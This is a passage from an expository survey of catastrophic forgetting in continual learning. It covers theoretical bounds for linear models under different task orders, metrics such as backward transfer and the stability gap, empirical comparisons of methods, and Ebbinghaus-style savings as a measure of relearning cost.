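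The model therefore never gets farther from the joint solution, whatever the order of the tasks. It can still do badly on old tasks, because its error on each one depends on the direction of the remaining gap between the model and that solution, as well as the gap's length.

### The angle between tasks

With two tasks, forgetting depends on the angle between them. If the lines in the two-weight model coincided or met at a right angle, training on the second task would cause no forgetting of the first. After a single pass, forgetting is greatest at 45°, the angle in that model.

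When two tasks alternate for k iterations in total, forgetting at angle θ is at most ½ · (cos² θ)ᵏ⁻¹ · sin² θ. This bound is largest when sin² θ = 1/k, so the worst angle shrinks as the tasks repeat. After ten rounds (k = 20), the worst angle is about 13°, and forgetting there is at most 0.009. Very similar tasks cause little forgetting at first, but each round removes only a small fraction of it.

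If the angle is small enough, the weights can take arbitrarily long to approach w*. The error still shrinks at a guaranteed rate, because a model that fits one of two nearly identical tasks almost fits the other. Evron and colleagues could therefore bound the error for every collection of tasks, although no such bound exists for the distance to w*.

A long sequence without repetition can be much worse. Suppose each task has one example with an input of length 1, so its solutions form a line through w* and its squared error is the squared distance to that line. After fitting the first task, the model is at a distance of 1 from w*. The first 9,900 tasks have almost the same line, and each of the last 100 turns the line by 0.9°, for a total of 90°. Fitting each of these 100 tasks multiplies the model's distance to w* by cos 0.9°, so the squared distance is still 0.976 at the end. The model's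 displacement from w* is then at a right angle to the lines of the first 9,900 tasks, so the average squared error over all 10,000 tasks is about 0.97.

The model in this example fitted each task perfectly while training on that task. Evron and colleagues prove that such constructions can bring forgetting to within a multiple of 1/√k of the maximum. Forgetting can therefore be catastrophic without some restriction on the order of tasks, even for a linear model that can fit all the tasks at once.

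### Tasks in a repeating cycle

Repeating a fixed set of tasks rules this out. If three or more tasks come round in a fixed cycle, then after more than T cycles the worst-case forgetting is at most

T² · min(1/√k, d/k).

With d = 1,000 weights and k = 1,000,000 iterations, 1/√k and d/k both equal 0.001. For ten tasks, T² is 100 and the bound is 0.1. For 100 tasks, T² is 10,000 and the bound is 10, which is uninformative because forgetting cannot exceed 1. With 100 tasks, the bound falls below 1 only after ten million iterations, when the model has trained on each task 100,000 times.

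Part of this pessimism comes from the proof, but the T² factor does not, because Evron and colleagues also construct tasks for which cyclic forgetting is at least T²/(24ek), or about T²/(65k). Jeong, Kong and colleagues narrowed the gap in *Nearly Optimal Bounds for Cyclic Forgetting* with an upper bound proportional to T²/m after m cycles, which is T³/k in terms of iterations. This bound does not depend on the number of weights.

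These are worst cases over all possible tasks, and the tasks in a real cycle may interfere far less. Yu and Diakonikolas (2026), in *Tight Convergence Bounds for the Classical Kaczmarz Method*, study the case in which every task is a single equation. Training in this way is then the same as a method for solving linear equations that Stefan Kaczmarz published in 1937. Their bound depends on the angles between the tasks' inputs. For 100 tasks whose inputs have a pairwise cosine of 0.1, it is about a hundred times smaller than the corresponding 2022 bound. If the inputs are all at right angles to each other, one cycle solves every task.

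### Random order

If each iteration draws a task at random, the T² factor disappears. Evron and colleagues showed in 2022 that expected forgetting is then at most 9(d − r)/k, where r is the average number of independent examples per task. In their experiment on 128 tasks designed to be hard for a cyclic order, forgetting fell faster when the tasks came in random order. But Yu and Diakonikolas find that a fixed cycle is faster when the equations are only weakly correlated.

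A short argument explains why random order helps. Training on a task reduces the squared distance to w* by at least the model's squared error on that task before training. The squared distance starts at 1 or less and cannot go below zero, so the reductions over k iterations total at most 1 and average at most 1/k. Because the next task is drawn at random, a model saved at a random iteration has an expected squared error of at most 1/k on a random task.

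However, an operator normally uses the last model, and this argument does not rule out a larger error at the end. Most of the progress since 2022 has been on that problem. In *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back*, Evron, Levinstein and colleagues (2025) showed that fitting a whole task to convergence is equivalent to one step of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method of training on randomly drawn data. The loss for that step is half the squared distance to the task's solutions, so a step of size 1 lands exactly on the nearest one. Researchers can therefore apply theorems about SGD to forgetting. Evron and colleagues used this to obtain the first bound for random order that does not depend on the number of weights. The bound is proportional to 1/k^(1/4).

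Attia and colleagues improved this to 1/√k later in 2025. In April 2026, Dereziński and Dong reached 1/k^(3/4) in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Randomized Kaczmarz and SGD with Greedy Step Size*. In June, they published a proof of the 1/k rate in *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm*. Gemini had proposed a link to operator theory, with faulty references, and ChatGPT turned the idea into an elementary proof. The proof compares a sequence of k + 1 random tasks with the sequences that leave out one of them. The effects of these omissions add up to less than a fixed constant, so the average effect of omitting one task is at most that constant divided by k + 1.

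No continual learning method can improve on the worst-case rate of 1/k by more than a constant factor. *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization* (2025) cites this limit and shows that regularization, which penalizes changes to the weights, achieves it. The 2026 proof shows that plain training, with no protection for old tasks, achieves the same rate. Schliserman and Koren (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*, give a simpler proof and extend the result, up to logarithmic factors, to other smooth convex losses.

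The table lists the number of iterations after which each bound guarantees forgetting of at most 0.01. It includes only bounds that hold for any number of weights. The figures leave out constant multipliers, so only their order of magnitude is meaningful.

| Order | Date | Bound | 10 tasks | 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic | 2022 | T²/√k | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| Cyclic | 2023 | T³/k | 100,000 | 100 million |
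| Random | April 2025 | 1/k^(1/4) | 100 million | 100 million |
| Random | Later in 2025 | 1/√k | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Random | April 2026 | 1/k^(3/4) | 460 | 460 |
| Random | June 2026 | 1/k | 100 | 100 |

Random order also limits forgetting when no task is repeated. Evron and colleagues proved in 2025 that if a model trains once on each of T tasks in shuffled order, expected forgetting is at most a constant times the smaller of 1/T^(1/4) and (d − r)/T. In the example with 10,000 lines, d is 2 and r is 1, so the second term is 0.0001. Shuffling those tasks would reduce forgetting from 0.97 to almost zero.

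It is uncertain how far these results apply to deep networks. Very wide networks can behave almost linearly during training, and the bounds then apply approximately. The bounds also cover only error on the training examples. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability* (2026) instead defines forgetting as the expected increase in error on the population from which an earlier task's examples were drawn. Forgetting then includes error from imperfect generalization within a task and across tasks, as well as error on the training data.

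### Why a bound on loss does not bound relearning cost

The bounds so far all limit loss but don't limit how long relearning a task takes, because they count a complete round of training as one iteration, however many gradient steps it needs.

A task with two examples shows how far the two measures can diverge. The first example has input (1, 0) and target 0.7, and the second has input (0, 0.1) and target 0.07, so both weights must reach 0.7. The mastery criterion is an error of at most 0.01 on each example, and the step size is 0.1, as in the two-weight model. Each step removes 10% of the error on the first example but only 0.1% of the error on the second, because its input is small. With both weights starting at zero, the first example takes 41 steps to meet the criterion and the second takes 1,945, so the first-learning cost is 1,945 steps.

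If later training returns one weight to zero, the results are as follows:

| Weight lost | Squared error on return | Relearning cost | Relearning ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.49 | 41 steps | 0.02 |
| Second | 0.0049 | 1,945 steps | 1.00 |

Losing the second weight causes a hundredth of the error, but relearning then takes as many steps as learning from scratch. A guarantee that loss stays below 0.01 would allow this outcome but exclude the one that takes only 41 steps to repair.

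A bound on loss can also bound the number of steps if learning in the slowest direction has a known minimum speed. The worst-case theorems include no such minimum because they cover every collection of tasks, including those where learning is arbitrarily slow in some directions. Bounding the relearning ratio would also require a lower bound on the number of steps needed to learn a task the first time. Even then, F(k) is an average, whereas the bound on steps applies to each task separately.

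### Perfect memory and hard searches

Random task order keeps average loss low, but an operator may need an agent that never fails an old task, whatever tasks follow. Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-HARD*, ask what such an agent would have to compute. Their definition of success can use any yes-or-no test of a model on a task, such as whether the loss is below a set limit. They call a continual learning algorithm optimal if, for any sequence from a given set of possible tasks, its model passes the test on every task so far after each new one. The algorithm may carry forward stored examples or other information alongside the model's weights.

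Each task has a set of weight settings that satisfy its criterion. After t tasks, the weights must lie in the overlap of all t sets. Knoblauch and colleagues show that an optimal continual learning algorithm could be used to decide whether such sets overlap, a problem that is NP-complete in general. Optimal continual learning is therefore NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

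Optimal algorithms also need what Knoblauch and colleagues call perfect memory, under mild conditions. The two-weight model illustrates why the current weights are not enough. Weights of (4, 0) fit both task A, which requires w₁ = 4, and a different task that requires w₁ − w₂ = 4. When task B arrives, the weights must move to (4, −2) if the earlier task was A and to (3, −1) if it was the other one. An agent that kept only its weights cannot tell which it needs. Perfect memory requires storing enough to distinguish earlier tasks that would require different choices later, but it does not require storing every example.

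Knoblauch and colleagues use this result to explain why methods that store or recreate old examples have tended to outperform those that only penalize weight changes. This explanation seems plausible, but the result is about guaranteed success on every sequence, so it does not establish how methods rank on ordinary ones.

The hardness result also concerns tasks in general, so particular classes of tasks can still be easy. For linear regression with a joint solution, an agent can store the independent equations it has seen and solve them together. There are never more than d of these, so memory stops growing and the computation is routine. The plain learner in the earlier theorems stores no equations, so a badly ordered sequence can make it forget earlier tasks.

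For broader classes of tasks, memory may have to keep growing. *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning* proves that a learner that must reach low error with high probability on each of k tasks needs, in general, memory that grows linearly with k, even if it may use models outside the class that generated the data. Keeping a separate model for each task also takes memory proportional to k, so in the worst case a single continual learner cannot improve on that linear growth.

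These results concern performance on old tasks without further training on them. They don't set a minimum on the memory needed by an agent that can get the old task's data again and retrain, or a maximum on how long the retraining would take.

### Average reward under limited computation

An agent with limited memory and computation has to choose what to keep. Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the objective should be the agent's average reward over an unlimited future, subject to a limit on computation. For a classifier, the reward can be its accuracy. Retention and quick relearning then matter only insofar as they raise the average. Forgetting information that will never be useful again does not lower the average, so Kumar and colleagues do not count it as catastrophic.

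One example from Kumar and colleagues is an agent that predicts electricity prices. At the end of each month, it trains a new network from scratch on the previous twelve months of data and discards the old one. This focuses the agent on recent conditions, but they think it is probably wasteful because the new network gains nothing from earlier computation. The agent also cannot learn skills that require more than a year of data.

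How much resetting hurts an agent depends on how quickly it learns and how long each task lasts. Suppose every task lasts 100,000 steps, and an agent gets no reward until it masters the task and a reward of 1 per step after that. An agent that resets before each task and learns it in 5,000 steps averages 0.95 per step. An agent that remembers recurring tasks and relearns them in 500 steps averages 0.995 on those and 0.95 on new ones. If 10% of the tasks are recurring, its overall average is 0.0045 higher than that of the agent that resets.

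Memory can also use computation that the agent would otherwise use for learning. If a new task then takes 5,600 steps to learn instead of 5,000, the remembering agent loses 0.006 on each new task, or 0.0054 overall, and the resetting agent performs better. If 20% of the tasks recur, the agent gains 0.009 from remembering and loses 0.0048, so remembering is worthwhile.

The resetting agent fails the cost bound for any c below 1, however high its average reward. Steps spent relearning a task earn no reward, so they lower the average, but the size of this effect depends on how often the task returns. An agent can therefore earn a high average reward while being slow to recover a skill it rarely needs.

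This objective is sensible for an operator who knows roughly which tasks will return, but operators often don't know. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually cannot write down the probabilities that govern a real environment, and those probabilities determine what is worth remembering. An average over an unlimited future also gives no weight to any single event with a finite reward. If an agent needs an emergency skill only once, losing that skill doesn't change the average, however large the damage.

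## Experiments that measure the drop in performance on earlier tasks

The theorems cover simplified learners, so for most neural networks, researchers must measure experimentally how much new training reduces performance on earlier tasks. In the most common experiment, they train a network on a sequence of tasks and test it on all of them after each stage. This measures retention, an approach that *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?* (2021) traces to psychology experiments such as Barnes and Underwood's with word lists.

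### The table of scores

*Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) puts the results in a table with a row for each stage of training and a column for each task. The entry a(i, j) is the accuracy on task j after training on task i, meaning the share of test examples that the network labels correctly. In the invented example below, every task is a choice between two labels, so guessing gives 50%.

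| Stage | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| After task 1 | 80% | 55% | 50% |
| After task 2 | 85% | 90% | 60% |
| After task 3 | 60% | 70% | 95% |

Final average accuracy is the mean of the last row, (60 + 70 + 95)/3 = 75%. A low average can come from forgetting or from a failure to learn. As van de Ven and colleagues point out, a network that scores 0% on the first of two tasks and 100% on the second has the same average as one that scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

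Lopez-Paz and Ranzato measure backward transfer by comparing each task's final score with its score just after the network trained on it. For T tasks, the formula is

BWT = 1/(T − 1) · Σ [a(T, i) − a(i, i)],

where the sum leaves out the last task. Here the two differences are 60 − 80 and 70 − 90, so backward transfer is −20 points. The entries above the diagonal give forward transfer in the same way. Before any training on them, tasks 2 and 3 had already reached 55% and 60%, an average of 7.5 points above the untrained network.

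*Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) instead subtracts the present score from the best past score. Task 1 peaked at 85% after training on task 2, so its forgetting score is 25 points. Task 2's forgetting score is 20, and the average is 22.5. The two measures differ because task 1 gained 5 points before losing 25, and backward transfer records only the net loss of 20.

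*Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) points out that the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, so comparing against the best past score can show forgetting where there is none. Suppose a language model always has an 80% chance of solving a problem, and researchers estimate this from 100 attempts at each of ten checkpoints. Each estimate is typically off by about 4 points, and the best of the ten will average about 86%. The forgetting score at the next checkpoint will then be around 6 points, although the model has forgotten nothing. Researchers can correct for this by choosing the best checkpoint with one part of the data and estimating its score with the rest. This correction may underestimate real forgetting, so a clearly positive result is good evidence of a loss.

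Because a frozen network would have a forgetting score of zero, Chaudhry and colleagues also report *intransigence*, the difference in accuracy on each new task between a reference model trained on all the data so far and the network. If the reference model scores 97% on task 3 in the example, where the network scores 95%, intransigence on that task is 2 points.

An average over test questions can also hide losses. If a model forgets ten facts and learns ten others, its accuracy stays the same. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) argue that knowing one US president does not make up for forgetting another. They compare answers to the same questions before and after training, and count changes from right to wrong separately from changes from wrong to right. Separate counts matter most for factual knowledge. In a task such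 as recognizing cats, the test pictures are largely interchangeable, and the operator usually wants to know the average.

### Comparison with a model trained on all the data

A drop from 60% to 30% is hard to interpret without knowing what score was possible. In *Measuring Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, Kemker, McClure and colleagues (2017) divide each score by that of an offline model, a network trained on all the data at once. If the offline model recognizes 62% of birds and the sequentially trained network recognizes 31%, the normalized score is 0.5.

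Three metrics summarize performance over the later training sessions. Ω_base is the average normalized accuracy on the first session's data, Ω_new is the average accuracy on each session's data immediately after training on it, and Ω_all is the average normalized accuracy on all data seen so far. Ω_base is measured relative to the offline model, so a network that never learned the first session well has a low Ω_base even if it forgets nothing.

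Kemker and colleagues compared a plain network with five methods for reducing forgetting:

- Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalizes changes to weights that matter for earlier sessions.
- PathNet finds a route through the network for each session and then freezes it.
- GeppNet stores all the training data and replays it.
- GeppNet+STM also stores everything, but replays only the examples it is unsure about.
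- The fixed expansion layer (FEL) uses sparse connections, so that each example changes only part of the network.

The data were handwritten digits from MNIST, photographs of 200 bird species and recordings of 100 kinds of sound. In the permutation experiment, every session used the same data with the input values shuffled in a new way. In the class experiment, the network first learned half the classes and then the rest one at a time. In the mixed experiment, it learned birds and then sounds, or the reverse. The table gives Ω_all averaged over the datasets and rounded to two decimal places.

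| Method | Permutation | One class at a time | Birds and sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.60 |
| EWC | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| PathNet | 0.71 | not applicable | 0.67 |
| GeppNet | 0.28 | 0.82 | 0.28 |
| GeppNet+STM | 0.23 | 0.79 | 0.22 |
| FEL | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

A different method came first in each experiment, and Kemker and colleagues concluded that none of them had solved catastrophic forgetting. EWC did very well when the sessions were as different as birds and sounds, but no better than the plain network when classes were added one at a time. PathNet had an advantage in the permutation experiment because the testers gave it the session label for each example.

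When the plain network learned birds one species at a time, its Ω_new was 1.000 and its Ω_base was 0.020, so it had forgotten almost all of the first 100 species. It may not have learned much about the new species either, because each later session contained only one, and a network that gives the newest label to every picture scores perfectly on that session. GeppNet had the opposite problem on permuted bird data, with an Ω_base of 0.606 and an Ω_new of 0.029.

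GeppNet did well with new classes, but it also took 1,123 minutes to train on the bird dataset, compared with 15 for the plain network. These methods are now historical, and their ranking is no guide to current ones. But a method's rank depended heavily on the kind of sequence, so a claim that a method prevents forgetting still needs evidence from more than one kind.

### Trade-off curves between old and new tasks

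All these scores depend on when training on the new task stops. Stopping early protects performance on the old task but limits performance on the new one. In *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks*, Goodfellow, Mirza and colleagues (2013) plotted the whole trade-off between old-task and new-task performance rather than choosing a single stopping point.

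Goodfellow et al. (2013) trained networks on an old task and then a new one. After every pass through the new data, they plotted each network's error on the old task against its error on the new one. They drew a curve along the lower left edge of the points, which shows the smallest error on the new task for each level of error on the old. If one method's curve lies below and to the left of another's everywhere, that method is better regardless of how much weight the old task is given.

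The experiment had three pairs of tasks:

- The first pair used the same handwritten digits with the pixels in two different orders.
- The second used positive and negative Amazon reviews from two product categories.
- The third combined Amazon reviews with digits.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested four activation functions, the formulas that determine each unit's output, with and without *dropout*, which switches off randomly chosen units during training. They ran each of the eight combinations with 25 random choices of network size, learning rate and other settings. Dropout gave the best trade-off on all three task pairs, but the ranking of the activation functions changed from pair to pair.

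Dropout may help partly because it works best with larger networks, which have more room for both tasks. But on the pair that combined reviews with digits, dropout improved the results even though the best networks were usually smaller. The curves follow the best points from 25 networks for each method, which favors lucky runs, so a user who trains one network should expect worse results.

Pfülb and Gepperth (2019), in *A comprehensive, application-oriented study of catastrophic forgetting in DNNs*, object that many experiments use settings chosen with information that a deployed system would not have. Goodfellow and colleagues, for example, used data from the first task to decide when to stop training on the second. Pfülb and Gepperth compared two ways of scoring a network on both tasks together. One uses the best accuracy reached during training on the second task, and the other uses the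 accuracy at the end of that training. Identifying the best accuracy requires data from the first task.

The difference between the best and final accuracy was large for EWC when the first task had nine classes and the second had one. In several runs, the best accuracy was about 90%, but it came at the very start, before the network had learned the new class. Knowing only the old classes is enough to get about nine tenths of such a test right. In some of these runs, the final accuracy was much lower because the network had forgotten old classes while learning the new one.

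They also found that shuffling the pixels is a weak test of forgetting. No method forgot catastrophically when the second task was a shuffled version of the first, not even a plain network that failed on every other kind of sequence. However, their sequences had only two tasks. In Kemker and colleagues' longer permutation experiment, the plain network's Ω_base on digits was 0.434, so shuffled tasks can cause substantial forgetting when there are enough of them.

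### The dip just after a task switch

Most experiments test a network only when it finishes a task. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, tested after every weight update and found that accuracy on old tasks often fell sharply just after the switch to a new task, then partly recovered. They called this the *stability gap*. It occurred even with replay, which is meant to preserve performance on old tasks.

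The two-weight model has the same dip when it learns task A and then trains on A and B together, adding the two gradients at each step with a step size of 0.1. The error on A starts at zero, so at first only B's gradient moves the weights, and the output on A falls. As the error on A grows, so does A's gradient, which eventually turns w₁ back toward 4. The error on A peaks at 0.58 after eight steps and falls back below 0.05 at step 75, so tests at the end of training would find almost no forgetting.

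De Lange and colleagues give the same explanation for replay. A well-learned old task produces almost no gradient at the switch, so the new task dominates the first updates. The stored examples only have an effect once the network starts to get them wrong. Replay therefore preserves old skills partly by relearning them, so some of the relearning already happens during training on the new task.

The *average minimum accuracy* measures the dip by taking the lowest accuracy on each earlier task since the network learned it, then averaging these values across tasks. *Worst-case accuracy* combines this average with accuracy on the current task, giving each task equal weight. *Windowed forgetting* is the largest drop in accuracy within a fixed number of consecutive tests, which distinguishes a sudden collapse from a slow decline.

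In one experiment, a network with replay learned 100 classes of photographs in 20 tasks. Its final average accuracy was 32.9%, but its worst-case accuracy was 4.1% and its average minimum accuracy was 0.5%. Accuracy on nearly every earlier task therefore fell almost to zero at some point after the network learned that task. These minimums can occur at different times, so the network did not necessarily forget all the tasks at once.

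Less frequent testing made the dip look smaller. The table gives the average minimum accuracy for the photographs and for the handwritten digits, which were split into five tasks of two digits each.

| Updates between tests | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.0% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 77.4% | 1.4% |
| 100 | 91.3% | 3.1% |
| 1,000 | 91.3% | 3.6% |

In a third experiment, which used small pictures of vehicles and animals, accuracy on one task dropped to zero. Testing every 100 updates missed this drop completely in two of the five runs.

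Larger differences between tasks also deepen the dip more than they lower final accuracy. De Lange and colleagues trained a network on three sets of digits, each rotated further than the last. When they increased the rotation between tasks from 10° to 80°, final average accuracy fell by 6.6 points, while average minimum accuracy fell by 25.1 points, from 94.3% to 69.2%.

The dip remained even when the network stored every example, and it also appeared with EWC and three other methods that do not rely on plain replay. *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven, 2026) reports the same dip in simple control tasks, even though the agents could keep practicing all the earlier tasks. Methods that freeze a separate part of the network for each task avoid the dip, because the parts that earlier tasks use cannot change.

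The training algorithm also contributes to the dip. *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (2025) found the clearest dips with algorithms that use momentum, in which each update includes part of the previous ones. After a switch between tasks, momentum moves the weights too far. Resetting it often made the dip smaller. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) substantially reduced the dip by replacing the abrupt switch with a smoother one.

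How much the stability gap matters depends on how the operator uses the network. If a robot keeps working while it learns, a few seconds of failure on an old task could cause an accident. An operator who trains a copy and deploys it only after testing can ignore a temporary drop in performance.

### What a score of zero hides

Once accuracy reaches zero, it cannot reflect any further forgetting. *The Gentle Collapse* (Anwar, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) instead examines the probabilities behind the answers. A classifier usually ends with a softmax, a function that turns the network's raw outputs into one probability for each class. The class with the highest probability is its answer.

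They give an example with four classes in which two networks both misclassify a picture. The first gives the correct class a probability of 0.48 and a wrong class 0.49. The second gives the correct class 0.05 and the others 0.10, 0.70 and 0.15. Accuracy is zero in both cases, but the first network is close to the right answer.

Anwar and colleagues define six measures, all scaled from 0 to 1 with higher values better:

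- *True-label confidence* is the probability of the correct class, 0.48 and 0.05 in the example.
- The *confusion margin* is 1 plus that probability minus the highest probability of any class, which gives 0.99 and 0.35.
- *True-label rank* is 1 if the correct class comes first and 0 if it comes last. The correct class is second of four in the first network and last in the second, for scores of 0.67 and 0. Two variants give more weight to differences near the top of the ranking.
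- *Normalized KL* is based on the logarithm of the correct class's probability, and reaches zero when that probability is no higher than a uniform guess.

They applied these measures to a network that learned the 100 image classes of CIFAR-100 in five tasks of 20, with a replay buffer of 2,000 images. In 31 observations, accuracy on a class was exactly zero. The middle half of the confusion margins ran from 0.32 to 0.50, and one reached 0.85. The median true-label rank was 0.65, or about 36th place out of 100. True-label confidence and normalized KL varied much less, with middle halves of 0.00 to 0.01 and 0.02 to 0.04, so these two measures, like accuracy, were at or near their minimum.

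Anwar and colleagues interpret the spread in the confusion margin as different degrees of forgetting, but this is doubtful. The probability of the correct class was close to zero in most of these observations, so the margin was roughly 1 minus the probability of the network's wrong answer. Margins of 0.32 and 0.50 then mean that the network assigned its wrong answers probabilities of about 68% and 50%. This difference between the classes may have little to do with how much the network retained about them. True-label rank is more informative because it depends on where the correct class stands among the others. However, a forgotten class may outrank classes that the network has not yet trained on, which would raise its score even if the network retained nothing about it.

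The measures helped reduce forgetting. With ordinary replay, the forgetting score on CIFAR-100 was 53.2 points. It fell to 44.5 when the network replayed classes according to the recent trend in a logarithmic version of true-label rank. When the trend covered only three passes through the data, this method reached a final accuracy of 41.1%, compared with 36.3% for ordinary replay and 34.8% for replay based on the trend in accuracy. Accuracy changes in jumps, so its short-term trend is mostly noise. The network's ordinary loss, which also changes smoothly, worked about as well as the new measure.

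None of these experiments retrained the network on the classes it had forgotten, so they do not show whether a class at zero accuracy is quicker to relearn when its margin or rank is high.

### How large a drop counts as catastrophic

Which of two networks forgot more can depend on whether the drop is measured in points or as a share of the original score. If one network falls from 90% to 60% and another from 40% to 20%, the first loses more points (30 versus 20), but the second loses a larger share of its original score (a half versus a third). *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) introduced a relative measure because the absolute drop can favor a network that never learned much. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) likewise defines forgetting as 1 minus the ratio of the present score to the original, and *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (2024) divides the temporary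 dip by the starting accuracy.

Even the relative drop can be misleading. *Towards Practical Tool Usage for Continually Learning LLMs* (2024) compares a fall from 80% to 60% with one from 30% to 27%. The second is smaller in both absolute and relative terms, but it may be the more serious problem because that model could barely do the task before the drop.

A network that has forgotten a task can often still score well above zero by guessing. In the invented table, accuracy on task 1 fell from 85% to 60%, a loss of 29% of its best score. But guessing gives 50%, so the network lost 25 of its 35 points above chance, or 71%. The correction is (a − g)/(1 − g), where a is the accuracy and g is the accuracy from guessing. It converts 85% to 0.70 and 60% to 0.20.

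The floor also depends on how researchers set up the test. Chaudhry and colleagues describe a network that learns the ten digits in pairs. If the tester states which pair a picture belongs to, the network chooses between two labels, and guessing is right 50% of the time. Otherwise it chooses among all ten, and guessing is right 10% of the time. A network that always answers with the newest pair scores zero on older digits in the ten-way test, even if it can still tell a 0 from a 1. In De Lange and colleagues' ten-way experiment, a network with no protection against forgetting had a forgetting score of 99.7 points.

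Adding classes also makes classification harder. A network that first learns cats and trucks may make more mistakes on cats once dogs are a possible answer. *Incremental Learning with Maximum Entropy Regularization* (2019) argues that the standard forgetting score wrongly counts this confusion between similar classes as forgetting. Comparing the network with one trained on all the classes together helps separate confusion from forgetting, since the jointly trained network would also confuse some cats with dogs.

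Luck can also change individual answers from right to wrong. Harmon and colleagues subtract an estimate of these changes, but their formula can subtract too little. Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers on a four-option test and guesses the rest, both before and after training. It scores 70% both times, but 7.5% of its answers change from right to wrong by luck alone. The formula subtracts only 3 points, leaving an apparent loss of 4.5 points, because Harmon and colleagues assume that an earlier lucky guess is as likely to be right the second time as any other answer.

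Results also vary between training runs that differ only in their random seed, the number that determines the initial weights and the order of the data. Anwar and colleagues ran each method three times. On a second image collection, giving more weight to the most forgotten examples during replay reduced the forgetting score from 55.0 to 53.4 points, but the weighted method's results had a standard deviation of 1.6, so the improvement could easily be chance. Small test sets add noise too, especially to worst-case measures, which pick out the most extreme result. When De Lange and colleagues cut their digit test set to 100 images per task, windowed forgetting over ten updates rose from 18 to 25 points, although the networks were forgetting no faster.

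Researchers have no agreed threshold for calling a drop catastrophic. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato apply the word to large negative backward transfer, but do not say how large. Pfülb and Gepperth reserve it for an abrupt and nearly complete loss after a few updates, and accept that some gradual decay is probably unavoidable. Their definition excludes a network that loses 80 points gradually, one after each of 80 tasks.

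For a particular application, whether the agent still meets the mastery criterion matters more than the size of the drop. An agent that needs to score 90% to do its job can still do it after falling from 99% to 91%, but not after falling from 91% to 89%.

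## Experiments that measure how quickly an earlier task is relearned

Researchers can't tell from a score of zero on an old task how much training would restore performance. They have to train the learner on that task again and count the steps. Psychologists did this with people about a century before anyone tried it on neural networks, and they ran into several of the same difficulties.

### Savings in human memory

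Ebbinghaus, in *Memory* (1885), describes experiments he ran on himself. He memorized lists of 13 nonsense syllables until he could recite each list twice without a mistake. After an interval of between 20 minutes and 31 days, he relearned them to the same standard. Most tests covered eight lists. If L is the number of seconds he took to learn the eight lists and W is the number he took to relearn them, his savings as a percentage are

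Q = 100 · (L − W)/(L − 85).

The 85 seconds is the time spent on the final recitations. Suppose he needed 1,085 seconds to learn a set of lists and 750 to relearn it. Subtracting 85 from 1,085 leaves 1,000 seconds of actual learning, of which he saved 335, or 33.5%. Even a perfectly remembered set takes 85 seconds to recite, so without the correction its savings would be 92% instead of 100%. The savings score of an agent that has to play a hundred games to demonstrate mastery needs a similar correction.

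When Ebbinghaus relearned lists, he saved 58% of the original work after 19 minutes, about a third after a day, about a quarter after six days and a fifth after a month. Most of the loss came within the first day. He predicted that some savings would persist indefinitely, even after he could no longer recite any of the lists.

He also noticed that relearning time depended on more than memory. Lists he had learned in the morning took longer to relearn later in the day, partly because he was less alert by then, so he reduced those times before calculating the savings. A neural network that has lost plasticity poses the same problem, because it relearns slowly no matter how much it remembers.

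Psychologists now seldom use savings. Murre and Chessa (2023), in *Why Ebbinghaus' savings method from 1885 is a very 'pure' measure*, list three objections to the method:

- People improve at memorizing syllables with practice, so the second attempt may be faster even if they remember nothing. Ebbinghaus practiced at length before he began recording results.
- The scores can be unreliable when the criterion is one or two perfect recitations. A lower criterion, such as 80% correct, reduces this problem.
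- Savings of 40% are twice as large as savings of 20% only if learning proceeds at a constant rate.

If learning proceeds at a constant rate, savings exactly equal the fraction of a memory's strength that remains at the time of relearning, whatever the criterion. Suppose each second of study adds the same amount of strength, and reaching the criterion takes L seconds. If a fraction f of that strength remains, restoring the rest takes (1 − f)L seconds, so the savings are f.

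Murre and Chessa tested the assumption on another of Ebbinghaus's experiments, in which he repeated lists a fixed number of times and learned them to the criterion the next day. The next-day learning took him 1,270 seconds with no earlier practice, 863 seconds after 32 repetitions and 454 seconds after 64. A straight line that they calculated from his other results accounted for 99.75% of the variation. The 64 repetitions took about twice as long as learning the lists to the criterion, so practice beyond mastery still reduced relearning time.

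Neural networks generally don't learn at a constant rate, so their savings depend on the mastery criterion, as they did in the two-weight model.

### Retraining the addition network

Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, applied the savings method to McCloskey and Cohen's addition network. They first reproduced the network's forgetting. The network learned 16 sums involving a one and then trained on 16 sums involving a two. After one pass through the new sums, it got an average of 8.6 of the 16 earlier sums right, and after five passes only 2.8.

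They then trained the network on the ones again, mixed with sums involving a three, which it had never been trained on. If training on the twos had completely erased the ones, the network should have learned both sets at the same rate. Over the first 25 passes, it made significantly fewer errors on the ones. The two sets were equally hard for a new network trained on both from the start, so a difference in difficulty does not explain the result.

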